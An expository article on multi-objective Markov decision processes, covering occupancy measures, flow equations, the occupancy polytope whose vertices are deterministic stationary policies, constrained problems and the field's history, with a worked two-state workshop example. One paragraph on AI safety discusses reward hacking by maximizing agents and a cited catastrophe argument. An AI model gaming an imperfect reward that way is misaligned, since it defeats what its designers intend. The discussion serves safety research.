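# Occupancy-measure polytopes and the set of achievable expected-return vectors in multi-objective Markov decision processes

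## Decision processes with several metrics

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of sequential choice, in which each choice has an immediate result and affects the situation in which the next choice is made. Its uses include inventory control, queueing, maintenance, transport and healthcare (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*). It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and numerical feedback. In the textbook version, each step yields one number, called the reward, and the agent making the choices tries to maximize the expected total reward.

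Many decision problems involve more than one metric. A workshop, for example, has its output and its energy bill, and nobody may know the right exchange rate between them. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the combinations of totals an agent can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Every corner comes from a simple rule that fixes one action for each state. This result is useful for trading one total against another, and even more useful for an agent that must hit a chosen combination of totals without maximizing anything.

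### States, actions and vector rewards

Apart from the reward, a finite Markov decision process has five ingredients in the definition that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, give:

- a finite set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a finite set of actions (in many versions the available actions differ from state to state);
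- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ comes next when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a starting distribution μ, which gives the chance of each state at step 0;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and strictly below 1.

The word "Markov" refers to the transition probabilities. They depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

The reward is a vector r(s, a) with one component, called a metric, for each quantity of interest. Roijers and colleagues call the components objectives, and Feinstein and colleagues call them costs, but a metric need not be something anyone wants more or less of. For example, room temperature is a metric, but people want it to be neither too high nor too low. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) emphasize this point in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* and do not call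 the components "objectives". In some papers, the reward also depends on the next state. Averaging such a reward over the possible next states gives r(s, a) without changing any expected total.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected-return vector is

V(π) = E( r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ),

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E averages over everything random: the first state, the transitions and any dice the agent rolls. The addition works component by component, so V(π) has one entry per metric. The sum is always finite. If a metric never exceeds M in size at any step, its discounted total never exceeds M/(1 − γ).

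The starting distribution stays fixed, so each policy has exactly one expected-return vector. This assumption matters when there are several rewards. With one reward, some policy is best from every starting state at once, but Feinstein and colleagues show that with several, if an achievable vector is chosen separately for each starting state, there may be no single policy in the class they study that achieves them all.

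### A two-state example

In this example, an agent makes parts. It has two states, home and site, and starts at home. The discount factor is 1/2 and all transitions are deterministic. The metrics are parts made and energy used, in that order.

| State | Action | (parts, energy) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | rest | (0, 0) | home |
| home | craft | (1, 1) | home |
| home | travel | (0, 0) | site |
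| site | run | (6, 3) | site |
| site | go back | (0, 6) | home |

The numbers make for easy sums and have no other merit (the trip out uses no energy and the trip back uses six units).

A deterministic stationary policy fixes one action for each state, whatever the time or history. With three actions at home and two at site there are 3 × 2 = 6 of them. Seen from home they amount to only four distinct behaviours, because an agent that always rests or always crafts never gets to site, and its choice there makes no difference. The four are "rest", "craft", "run" (travel, then run forever) and "shuttle" (travel and go back, over and over). Their returns follow by adding up the rewards with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on:

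- Rest earns (0, 0) at every step, so its return is (0, 0).
- Craft earns (1, 1) at every step. The weights sum to 2, and the return is (2, 2).
- Run earns nothing at step 0 and (6, 3) at every step from then on. The weights from step 1 onwards sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the return is (6, 3).
- Shuttle earns nothing on the even steps and (0, 6) on the odd ones. The odd weights sum to 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, and the return is (0, 4).

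So run makes six discounted parts for three units of energy, and shuttle burns four units with nothing to show for it.

### Policies that randomize or remember

An agent can randomize its choices in two ways. A randomized stationary policy fixes a probability for each action in each state and draws afresh at every visit. A mixed policy draws one deterministic stationary policy at the start and follows it throughout. Suppose that the agent stays at home and gives rest and craft a chance of one half each. Under the mixed policy, the first ten steps contain either ten crafts or none. Under the randomized stationary policy, they contain five on average, and the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, cite a process with only two deterministic stationary policies in which no mixture of the two reproduces the histories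 of any policy that truly randomizes at each visit. Determining whether this difference affects expected returns requires occupancy measures, which are discounted counts of how often a policy uses each state-action pair.

These names vary across the literature. Denardo and colleagues reserve the unqualified term "stationary" for policies that do not randomize, and Dima and colleagues call deterministic stationary policies "pure Markov policies".

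Policies with memory are the widest class. They may use everything that has happened so far, including past states, past actions and the number of steps. In the example, "craft once, then rest forever" is such a policy, and it returns (1, 1). It is not stationary because it first crafts and later rests in the same state. Dima and colleagues formalize memory as a finite set of memory states. At each step, the policy uses the current memory state and the current state of the world to give joint probabilities for the next action and the next memory state. A mixed policy fits this scheme because the memory can store the result of the opening draw and never change.

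Memory can improve returns when an agent may not randomize. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from White (1982) with one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose that more of both metrics is better and that γ is 0.9. Always taking the third action returns (10, 10). Alternating between the other two returns about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both metrics. A deterministic stationary policy cannot alternate, because it always takes the same action in the single state, but an agent that can tell odd steps from even ones can.

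### Maximizing a weighted sum and hitting a target

The usual way to handle several metrics is to combine them into one. A weight vector w has one number for each metric, and the agent maximizes the weighted sum w · V(π) = w₁V₁(π) + w₂V₂(π) + … . Weighting commutes with adding up rewards and with taking expectations, so this is equivalent to giving the agent the single reward w · r(s, a) at each step. Roijers and colleagues recall that an ordinary one-reward problem like this always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that one such policy is optimal for all starting distributions simultaneously. Neither randomizing nor using memory can improve on it. Randomizing doesn't help because the value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the options, which never exceeds the largest of them.

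In the example, we therefore only need to compare four numbers. With weights (1, −1), one part offsets one unit of energy, and rest, craft, run and shuttle score 0, 0, 3 and −4, so run is best. If energy counts three times as heavily, the weights are (1, −3), the scores are 0, −4, −3 and −12, and rest is best. With weights (0, 1), the goal is to use as much energy as possible, and shuttle is best with a score of 4. Roijers and colleagues allow only positive weights that sum to 1, which makes sense when more of every metric is better. For metrics in general, the weights may have any sign.

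In the other task, the agent receives a target, either a vector g or a convex set G of vectors (one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points). It must find a policy π with V(π) = g or with V(π) in G. Dima and colleagues call such a set an aspiration set. Their example is buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any proportion, for at most one euro each. In the workshop, "at least two parts for at most two units of energy" is a target set, and craft meets it. A policy either meets the target or misses it, and all policies that meet it count as equally good unless someone adds another criterion.

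This task is related to an older one in constrained decision processes, where the agent must keep several expected returns above given thresholds, usually while maximizing another. The feasibility problem is to determine whether any policy satisfies the thresholds. Dima and colleagues also place their targets among those of other non-maximizing designs. Decision transformers, which are sequence models that generate actions to fit a desired return, target a single number, while active inference agents target a probability distribution over observations. A convex set of expected-return vectors lies between these in complexity.

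An agent may need to randomize to hit a target, although a maximizer never does. Feinstein and colleagues repeat a minimal example in which an agent chooses left or right once, and the choice decides which of two metrics grows by one unit at every later step. With γ = 1/2, a deterministic policy returns either (1, 0) or (0, 1), even if it uses memory, because only the first choice has any effect. A fair coin toss gives an expected return of (1/2, 1/2). An agent with that target has to toss the coin, and it meets the target only in expectation, since each run still returns (1, 0) or (0, 1).

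Some AI safety researchers build agents around targets because they distrust maximization. A reward function only approximates what its designers want, and a strong maximizer tends to find the places where the approximation is wrong. Dima and colleagues cite this problem, known as reward hacking, together with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a fixed, imperfect objective over outcomes produces catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. The paper's remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities, so its theorem supports the concern about maximization but leaves open whether targets would solve the problem. Dima and colleagues also argue that when many policies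 meet the same target, the designer can use the remaining freedom to prefer cautious actions.

### Hulls, vertices and faces

The rest of the subject needs a little convex geometry, which a two-dimensional example is enough to explain. Suppose a board has five pins, at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3), (0, 3) and (1, 1). A rubber band stretched around all of them forms a rectangle four units wide and three high, and the pin at (1, 1) lies inside without touching the band.

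A convex combination of points is a weighted average with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For example, half of (0, 0) plus half of (4, 3) is (2, 1.5), the centre of the rectangle. The convex combinations of two points form the segment between them. The convex hull of a set is the set of all convex combinations of its points, which for the five pins is the rectangle and its interior. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) gives the same definition with a probability distribution as the weights, which suits a mixed policy well. Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" in a narrower sense, common in work on multiple objectives, for the policies that are optimal under some positive weight vector. From here on, the term has its geometric meaning.

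A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points. In the plane, it is a polygon without dents (or, in degenerate cases, a segment or a single point). Its vertices are its corners, the points that are not convex combinations of other points of the polytope. The rectangle has four vertices. The pin at (1, 1) is not a vertex, and it can be written as a convex combination of the vertices in more than one way. One combination has weights 5/12 on (0, 0), 1/4 on (4, 0) and 1/3 on (0, 3). Another has weights 1/2, 1/6 and 1/4 on those same vertices, in that order, and 1/12 on (4, 3).

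A face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function w · x is largest over the polytope (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*). For the rectangle, w = (1, 1) gives the single corner (4, 3), where the function equals 7. With w = (1, 0), the function is largest all along the right-hand side, so that side is also a face. With w = (0, 0), the function is zero everywhere, so the face is the whole rectangle. Vertices are the faces of dimension 0, and edges are the faces of dimension 1. The function w · x has the same form as a weighted sum of metrics.

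A point is in the interior if a small enough disc around it fits inside the polytope, and the other points of the polytope make up the boundary. No linear function, except a constant one, reaches its maximum over the polytope at an interior point, because a small enough step in the direction of its weight vector w stays inside the polytope and raises the function. At (1, 1), for example, the function with w = (1, 1) has the value 2, and a small step up and to the right raises it. In higher dimensions, a ball replaces the disc. If the polytope lies flat in a larger space, like a sheet of card in a room, no ball fits inside it, so "interior" means the interior within the sheet's own plane, which mathematicians call the relative interior.

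## Occupancy measures

The expected return of a policy depends only on how often the policy uses each action in each state, with later uses counting for less. These discounted counts form the policy's occupancy measure. The occupancy measures that policies can produce are exactly the nonnegative solutions of a set of linear equations, one for each state. Any question about expected returns is therefore a question about these solutions, even for policies that depend on past states and actions.

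### Discounted counts

The occupancy measure of a policy π has one entry for each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

The policy π, the transitions and the starting distribution μ together determine the probabilities. If a state-action pair is certain to be used at step 0, that step adds 1 to the pair's count. If it is certain to be used at step 1, that step adds γ, and so on. The agent takes exactly one action at each step, so the entries always sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

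The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than ending for good. Then γᵗ is the probability that step t happens, and x(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the process ends. Under this interpretation, which Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024) recall in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, discounted processes are a special case of processes that eventually stop. With γ = 1/2, the workshop closes after each step with probability 1/2 and stays open for two steps on average.

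In the order rest, craft, travel, run, go back, the workshop's four simple policies have these occupancy measures:

- Rest: (2, 0, 0, 0, 0).
- Craft: (0, 2, 0, 0, 0).
- Run: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), for one trip at step 0 and later runs whose weights sum to 1.
- Shuttle: (0, 0, 4/3, 0, 2/3), because the agent travels on the even steps, whose weights sum to 4/3, and goes back on the odd ones.

Denardo and his co-authors call occupancy measures "occupation vectors", and older papers use the term "state-action frequencies". Many texts, including the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), multiply every entry by 1 − γ so that the entries form a probability distribution. Under that convention, the vector for run is (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0), and all returns are also multiplied by 1 − γ.

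### Returns as weighted sums

The expected reward at step t is the sum of P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Multiplying by γᵗ, adding over all steps and collecting the terms that belong to each pair gives

V(π) = Σ r(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

Changing the order of summation is harmless because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. The formula holds for each metric separately. In the workshop,

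parts = x(craft) + 6 x(run),

energy = x(craft) + 3 x(run) + 6 x(go back).

For shuttle, this gives no parts and 6 × 2/3 = 4 units of energy, as before.

The expected return is thus a linear function of x. If one occupancy measure is halfway between two others, its return vector is halfway between theirs. Denardo and colleagues point out that two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return for every reward function. Conversely, two policies with different occupancy measures have different expected returns for at least one reward function, because a reward of 1 for taking action a in state s and 0 otherwise has expected return x(s, a). An occupancy measure therefore contains exactly the information needed to compute the expected return for every reward function.

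### The flow equations

Write x(s) for the sum of x(s, a) over the actions available in s, which is the discounted number of visits to s. A visit at step 0 comes from the starting distribution. A visit at step t + 1 comes from some state s′ and action a′ at step t, so

P(sₜ₊₁ = s) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) P(sₜ = s′, aₜ = a′).

This holds for every policy, because once the current state and action are known, the earlier history has no influence on the next state. Multiplying by γᵗ⁺¹, adding over all t and including the visit at step 0 gives the flow equation for s:

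x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), summed over all pairs (s′, a′).

In words, the visits to a state equal its starting mass plus the discounted inflow from all states, including itself. The workshop has two such equations. For home, where the agent starts and where resting, crafting and going back lead,

x(rest) + x(craft) + x(travel) = 1 + ½ (x(rest) + x(craft) + x(go back)).

For the site, which has no starting mass,

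x(run) + x(go back) = ½ (x(travel) + x(run)).

Shuttle satisfies both equations. Its visits to home are 4/3 = 1 + ½ × 2/3, and its visits to the site are 2/3 = ½ × 4/3. The vector (0, 0, 0, 2, 0), which represents running from the first step onwards, satisfies neither because the agent begins at home, not at the site. The home equation would become 0 = 1 and the site equation 2 = 1.

### From policies to solutions and back

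The central result has two halves:

1. The occupancy measure of every policy, including policies with memory, is a nonnegative solution of the flow equations.
2. Every nonnegative solution x is the occupancy measure of a randomized stationary policy, namely the one with π(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s). Where x(s) = 0, the choice of action is arbitrary.

The derivation of the flow equations already proves the first half, since it made no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions.

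For the second half, start from a nonnegative solution x and define π by the formula. Let Q(s′, s) be the probability that an agent following π moves from s′ to s in one step, which is the sum of π(a | s′) P(s | s′, a) over the actions. Since x(s′, a) = x(s′) π(a | s′) for every pair, the flow equations become

x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′) Q(s′, s), summed over s′.

Let y(s) be the discounted number of visits that π really makes to s. By the first half, y satisfies the same equations. Subtract one set from the other and write d(s) = x(s) − y(s). The starting masses cancel, which leaves

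d(s) = γ Σ d(s′) Q(s′, s).

We take absolute values and sum over all states. The probabilities Q(s′, s) sum to 1 over s, so the total of |d(s)| is at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, the total is zero, so x(s) = y(s) in every state. At every visit to state s, the policy π takes action a with probability π(a | s), so the discounted number of times it uses the pair (s, a) is y(s) π(a | s) = x(s) π(a | s) = x(s, a), which completes the proof. *Linear Programming Methods* reaches the same conclusion by inverting a matrix.

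Together, the two halves show that memory does not improve the expected returns an agent can achieve if it can randomize. Every policy's occupancy measure solves the flow equations, and the formula converts it into a randomized stationary policy with the same expected return on every metric. In White's one-state example, alternating between the actions worth (3, 0) and (0, 3) returned about (15.8, 14.2). An agent without memory gets the same vector in expectation by choosing the first action with probability 10/19 at every step and the second otherwise.

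The workshop offers a richer case. Suppose that the agent travels, runs once, goes back and then crafts forever. It needs memory for this. Its single uses of travel, run and go back have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and its crafts have weights that sum to 1/4. The occupancy measure is (0, 1/4, 1, 1/2, 1/4). Home has 5/4 discounted visits and the site has 3/4, so the recovered policy is:

- at home, craft with probability 1/5 and travel with probability 4/5;
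- at the site, run with probability 2/3 and go back with probability 1/3.

Both policies return (3.25, 3.25), but they agree only in their discounted totals, not at each step. At step 1, the agent with memory is certain to be at the site, while the agent with the recovered policy is there with probability 4/5. To match the probabilities at every step, a policy has to use the step number. Piunovskiy and Zhang cite the Derman–Strauch lemma, which states that for any policy, some policy that depends only on the current state and the step number gives the same joint probabilities of state and action at each step.

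*Linear Programming Methods* states the theorem for starting distributions that give every state a positive probability. Every state is then visited, and each randomized stationary policy has its own occupancy measure. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, also allows states with zero starting probability. The theorem still holds, but some states may then have x(s) = 0, and policies that differ only in those states share an occupancy measure. In the workshop, the agent never starts at the site, and the six deterministic stationary policies have only four distinct occupancy measures.

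### Trajectories, long-run shares and values

An occupancy measure differs from a probability distribution over complete sequences of states and actions. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, call the latter a strategic measure, as do Denardo and his co-authors. A strategic measure determines the occupancy measure, but different strategic measures can have the same occupancy measure. For example, three policies have the occupancy measure (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and return (1, 1): "craft once, then rest forever", the randomized stationary policy that gives rest and craft a chance of one half each, and the mixed policy that gives them the same chances. The chance that the agent never crafts is one half under the mixed policy and zero under the other two.

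A stationary distribution, unlike a discounted occupancy measure, gives the long-run share of time that a process spends in each state. It solves balance equations that have neither a starting mass nor a discount. Under shuttle, the agent spends half of its time in each state in the long run. The discounted visits are 4/3 and 2/3, so home has two thirds of them, because the agent starts there and earlier steps count for more. *Linear Programming Methods* describes the normalized entries as proportions of time, which is correct only if time is discounted too. In "randomized stationary policy", "stationary" means that the rule stays the same over time, although the state probabilities may still change from step to step.

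Value functions answer a different question. For a single reward, the optimal value v(s) is the largest expected return that an agent can get when it starts from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, the basis of the solution method called dynamic programming:

v(s) = the maximum over actions a of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

A value function is defined for one reward and all starting states, whereas an occupancy measure is defined for one policy and one starting distribution and does not depend on the reward. With the weights (1, −1) from the workshop, running earns 3 per step, going back earns −6, and crafting, resting and travelling earn 0. The values are v(site) = 6 and v(home) = 3.

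The two concepts meet in linear programming, the maximization or minimization of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. One program has the occupancies as its unknowns. It maximizes Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) subject to the flow equations and x ≥ 0. Its partner, which mathematicians call the dual program, has the values as unknowns. It minimizes Σ μ(s) v(s) subject to

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every pair (s, a).

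Each state has one flow equation in the first program and one unknown value in its dual, and the two programs have the same optimal value. In the workshop, the best occupancy measure is (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). It gives an objective value of 3 x(run) − 6 x(go back) = 3, which equals v(home). The dual inequalities for travel and run, the two actions in use, hold with equality.

### Several constraints and one Bellman equation

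For a single reward, either program will do. Constraints on further metrics are much easier to express in terms of occupancies. Suppose that the workshop wants as many parts as possible while its expected energy use stays at or below two units. Among the four simple policies, only rest and craft stay within this budget, and craft makes two parts. In terms of occupancies, the budget is one more linear row:

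x(craft) + 3 x(run) + 6 x(go back) ≤ 2.

The best solution is (2/3, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 0), which makes four parts for two units of energy. No policy can do better, because the number of parts, x(craft) + 6 x(run), is never more than twice the energy. The formula for recovering a policy gives a rule under which the agent rests or travels with equal probability at each step at home, and always runs at the site.

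No single Bellman equation gives this answer, because it compares the actions in each state separately and assumes that the best way to continue depends only on the current state. A budget on an expected total breaks this assumption. Every action at the site immediately uses at least three units of energy, so an agent that started there could not keep to a budget of two. An agent that starts at home can run at the site and stay within the budget, because it may arrive late and energy used later is discounted. Whether an action is acceptable therefore depends on where the agent started and on how much energy it would have used if the coin had fallen differently, and the current state contains neither. Kallenberg fixes a starting distribution for constrained problems because in general no policy is optimal from every start. He adds that policy improvement and successive approximation, the standard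 iterative methods for unconstrained problems, cannot handle constrained ones.

One repair is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier for energy and maximize parts minus the multiplier times energy. In the workshop, the critical multiplier is two parts per unit of energy. Running is optimal below this value but exceeds the budget, while resting is optimal above it but makes no parts. At exactly two, both actions score zero, so any mix of them at home satisfies the Bellman equation for the modified reward. Only the budget constraint determines that they must be chosen with equal probability. Each further constraint adds another multiplier, and *Linear Programming Methods* notes that more constraints generally require more randomization. In the linear program over occupancies, each constraint is another row, and a requirement to hit a value exactly is an equality row.

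In 1983, linear programming was the only technique Kallenberg knew for such problems. Feinberg and colleagues list convex analysis, Lagrange multipliers and some forms of dynamic programming among the methods now in use.

### From inventory control to constrained processes

The approach began with *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (Manne, 1959), which formulated an infinite-horizon sequential decision problem as a linear program, offered as an alternative to Bellman's equation. The program's unknowns xᵢⱼ are the joint probabilities that the system is in state i and the decision is j. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), used inventory control as its example and added that the link between dynamic and linear programming is interesting regardless of its computational value. A note in the same issue, *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*,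 used the properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution needs no randomization.

Manne's program was for long-run average rewards. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits d'Épenoux with the discounted version in 1960, and De Ghellinck with a program for average rewards in the same year as Manne. The English version of d'Épenoux's work, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963), combines dynamic and linear programming for discounted costs. The discounted program leads to the flow equations above, with their starting mass and discount factor.

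Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre write in *The Linear Programming Approach* that the first papers on the method merely rephrased the optimality equations, which would make the values the unknowns. This does not fit Manne's own summary, in which the unknowns are joint probabilities of states and decisions.

Derman (1962) showed that, for several control problems, the optimal rules belong to a limited class and linear programming can find them. *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, which Derman co-wrote in 1965, extended this to finite-horizon problems and stressed that linear programming can handle many side constraints, which are difficult for dynamic programming. Derman's 1970 book has a chapter on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, and Kallenberg regards this chapter as the starting point for the study of constrained decision processes.

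Derman remarked in the same book that nobody had published a satisfactory treatment of the linear program with frequencies for average rewards in the general case, where the process may settle into different groups of states. This prompted Kallenberg, who was looking for a thesis subject in 1976, to take up the problem with his supervisor Hordijk. Hordijk and Kallenberg (1979) showed that one linear program is enough to find an optimal policy for average rewards. Kallenberg's 1983 monograph worked out the correspondence between policies and solutions for several kinds of total reward and gave algorithms for problems with constraints. It also showed that the policy improvement method is a version of the simplex method that changes the actions in several states at once.

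Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, studied the set of occupancy measures itself rather than the programs. Borkar allowed countably infinitely many states and proved that randomized stationary policies still produce every occupancy measure. The set of these measures is convex and compact, and compactness guarantees that any continuous objective on the set, linear or not, reaches its minimum. One can therefore minimize the largest of several expected costs, or require each cost to lie in a given closed set, which is close to the task of an agent with a target. One can also prescribe an occupancy measure and look for the policy that comes nearest to it. Borkar gave such problems with several criteria as the main reason for the work and called the results a small beginning. In a later handbook chapter, *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes*,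 Borkar calls traditional dynamic programming "infeasible or awkward" when there are constraints on secondary costs.

Altman's *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) developed the discounted theory for countably many states and actions and introduced approximations by finite models. His 1999 book gave a unified treatment of constrained decision processes. It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput in a queue, and treats finite models before infinite ones with unbounded costs. It covers linear programs, Lagrange multipliers and the amount of randomization an optimal policy needs. Denardo and colleagues cite the book for the result that randomized stationary policies produce the same set of occupancy measures as the class of all policies.

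## The occupancy polytope and its vertices

The nonnegative solutions of the flow equations form a polytope called the occupancy polytope. Its vertices are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies. In the workshop, the polytope is a tetrahedron with rest, craft, run and shuttle at its corners.

### Boundedness and dimension

Every nonnegative solution of the flow equations is an occupancy measure, so its entries sum to 1/(1 − γ). Each entry therefore lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the set of these solutions is bounded. By a standard theorem, a bounded set described by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a polytope, the convex hull of finitely many points. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same polytope in normalized form.

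With N state-action pairs and n states, the n flow equations are linearly independent because the coefficients for any choice of one action per state form an invertible n × n matrix. This matrix is invertible by the same argument that showed a stationary policy has only one solution. The difference between two solutions has total size at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. Without the condition x ≥ 0, the solutions therefore form an affine subspace of dimension N − n.

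The occupancy polytope is the part of this space where x ≥ 0. It has the full dimension N − n if some solution has only positive entries, because a small enough step from that solution in any direction within the space keeps the entries positive. If the agent can reach every state, the policy that gives all available actions equal probability has an occupancy measure with only positive entries. States that no policy can reach have zero entries in every occupancy measure, so they and their actions do not count toward the dimension.

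The workshop has five pairs and two states, so its polytope has dimension 5 − 2 = 3. Its flow equations simplify to

x(travel) = x(run) + 2 x(go back),

x(rest) = 2 − x(craft) − 2 x(run) − 3 x(go back).

The numbers for craft, run and go back determine the other two. These three can be any nonnegative numbers with x(craft) + 2 x(run) + 3 x(go back) ≤ 2. In these three coordinates, the region is a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2/3), which correspond to rest, craft, run and shuttle respectively.

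For long-run average costs, one of the balance equations follows from the rest. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, add the requirement that the entries sum to 1, so the number of independent equations again equals the number of states.

### A proof by counting positive entries

Each state-action pair has a column of coefficients in the flow equations. A nonnegative solution x is a vertex exactly when the columns for its positive entries are linearly independent. If these columns are dependent, there is a nonzero vector d that is zero wherever x is zero and whose multiples can be added to x without violating the equations. For small t > 0, both x + td and x − td are nonnegative solutions, and x is their midpoint, so x is not a vertex. Conversely, if x is not a vertex, it is a convex combination, with positive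 weights, of two distinct nonnegative solutions. Both are zero wherever x is zero because their entries are nonnegative. Their difference is therefore a vector d of the kind described above, so the columns are dependent.

In linear programming, a basis is a choice of n independent columns. Setting the entries for all other columns to zero and solving for the remaining n gives a basic solution, which is feasible if no entry is negative. The vertices of the polytope are the basic feasible solutions.

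Every deterministic stationary policy gives a vertex, because its occupancy measure is positive on at most one state-action pair per state, and the constraint columns for those pairs are linearly independent, as the dimension count showed.

For the other direction, let x be a vertex with k visited states. The state-action pairs with positive entries in x never lead to an unvisited state, since any inflow would make that state visited. Their columns are therefore nonzero only in the k equations for the visited states. Because x is a vertex, these columns are linearly independent, so there are at most k of them. Each visited state has at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, and the policy recovered from x is deterministic there. In the unvisited states, the policy can take any fixed action.

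A deterministic policy need not give a vertex if it is not stationary. For example, the policy "craft once, then rest forever" is deterministic, but its occupancy measure (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) is halfway between those of rest and craft, so it is not a vertex. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the polytope through all policies with memory, and its extreme points still correspond to deterministic stationary policies.

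### A proof from optimal policies

The other proof uses the fact that every problem with a single reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. A vertex is a face of dimension 0, so some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope only at that vertex. Take the function's coefficients as a reward r(s, a). Some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for this reward, so its occupancy measure maximizes the function and must be the vertex.

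This proves that every vertex comes from a deterministic stationary policy, but not the converse. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) use it only for that direction. For the converse, they use the zeros of the occupancy measure. If a deterministic occupancy measure were a convex combination of two others, both would be zero wherever it is zero. All three would then use the same actions in the same states, so they would be equal.

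Alternatively, one can construct a suitable reward by assigning 0 to the actions of the given policy and −1 to all others. The policy has return 0, and any policy that also has return 0 never uses another action, so it has the same occupancy measure. For shuttle, travel and go back have reward 0, while rest, craft and run have reward −1.

The construction works only if the reward can be chosen freely for every state-action pair. Wu and colleagues study a leader who can influence another agent only by adding bonuses in certain states. In one of their grid examples, two routes pass through the same bonus square and end at the same goal. Both routes earn the same return under every bonus, so neither can be the only optimal route.

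Since a polytope is the convex hull of its vertices, every occupancy measure is a weighted average of deterministic ones. Luo and Pappas prove the average-cost version directly. If some occupancy measure lay outside the hull of the deterministic ones, a hyperplane would separate it from them. Its coefficients would define a cost for which this measure has a lower average cost than every deterministic policy, but every cost has an optimal deterministic policy.

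### Six policies and four vertices

The workshop has six deterministic stationary policies but only four vertices. The possible bases explain the difference. There are ten ways to choose two of the five columns:

| Chosen pairs | Solution | Vertex |
|---|---|---|
| rest and craft | identical columns, so not a basis | none |
| rest with travel, run or go back | x(rest) = 2, the other entry 0 | rest |
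| craft with travel, run or go back | x(craft) = 2, the other entry 0 | craft |
| travel and run | 1 and 1 | run |
| travel and go back | 4/3 and 2/3 | shuttle |
| run and go back | 4 and −2, so not feasible | none |

Of the eight feasible bases, three give the rest vertex and three give the craft vertex. Both vertices are degenerate, meaning that a basic variable is zero. Six of the eight feasible bases pick one action for each state and correspond to the six policies. The other two, "rest and travel" and "craft and travel", pick two actions at home and none at the site.

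A starting distribution with positive mass on every state removes the degeneracy. Each x(s) is at least μ(s), so every vertex has exactly one positive entry per state, and different deterministic policies have different occupancy measures. If the workshop's agent starts at the site with probability 1/10, resting at home gives (1.8, 0, 0, 0.2, 0) when the agent runs at the site and (1.9, 0, 0, 0, 0.1) when it goes back. Crafting at home also gives two vertices, and the polytope becomes a triangular prism with six vertices. As the probability of starting at the site shrinks to zero, two of the three edges between the triangles shrink to points, which leaves the tetrahedron.

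A weaker condition is enough. *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022) assumes only that every state has a positive total in every solution, meaning that every policy visits every state. The polytope then has the same pattern of vertices, edges and higher faces as the set of randomized stationary policies, which *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) calls combinatorial equivalence. Three states with two actions each give a cube, which *Algebraic optimization of sequential decision problems* (2022) uses as an illustration. The workshop's policies form a prism because there are three options at home and two at the site.

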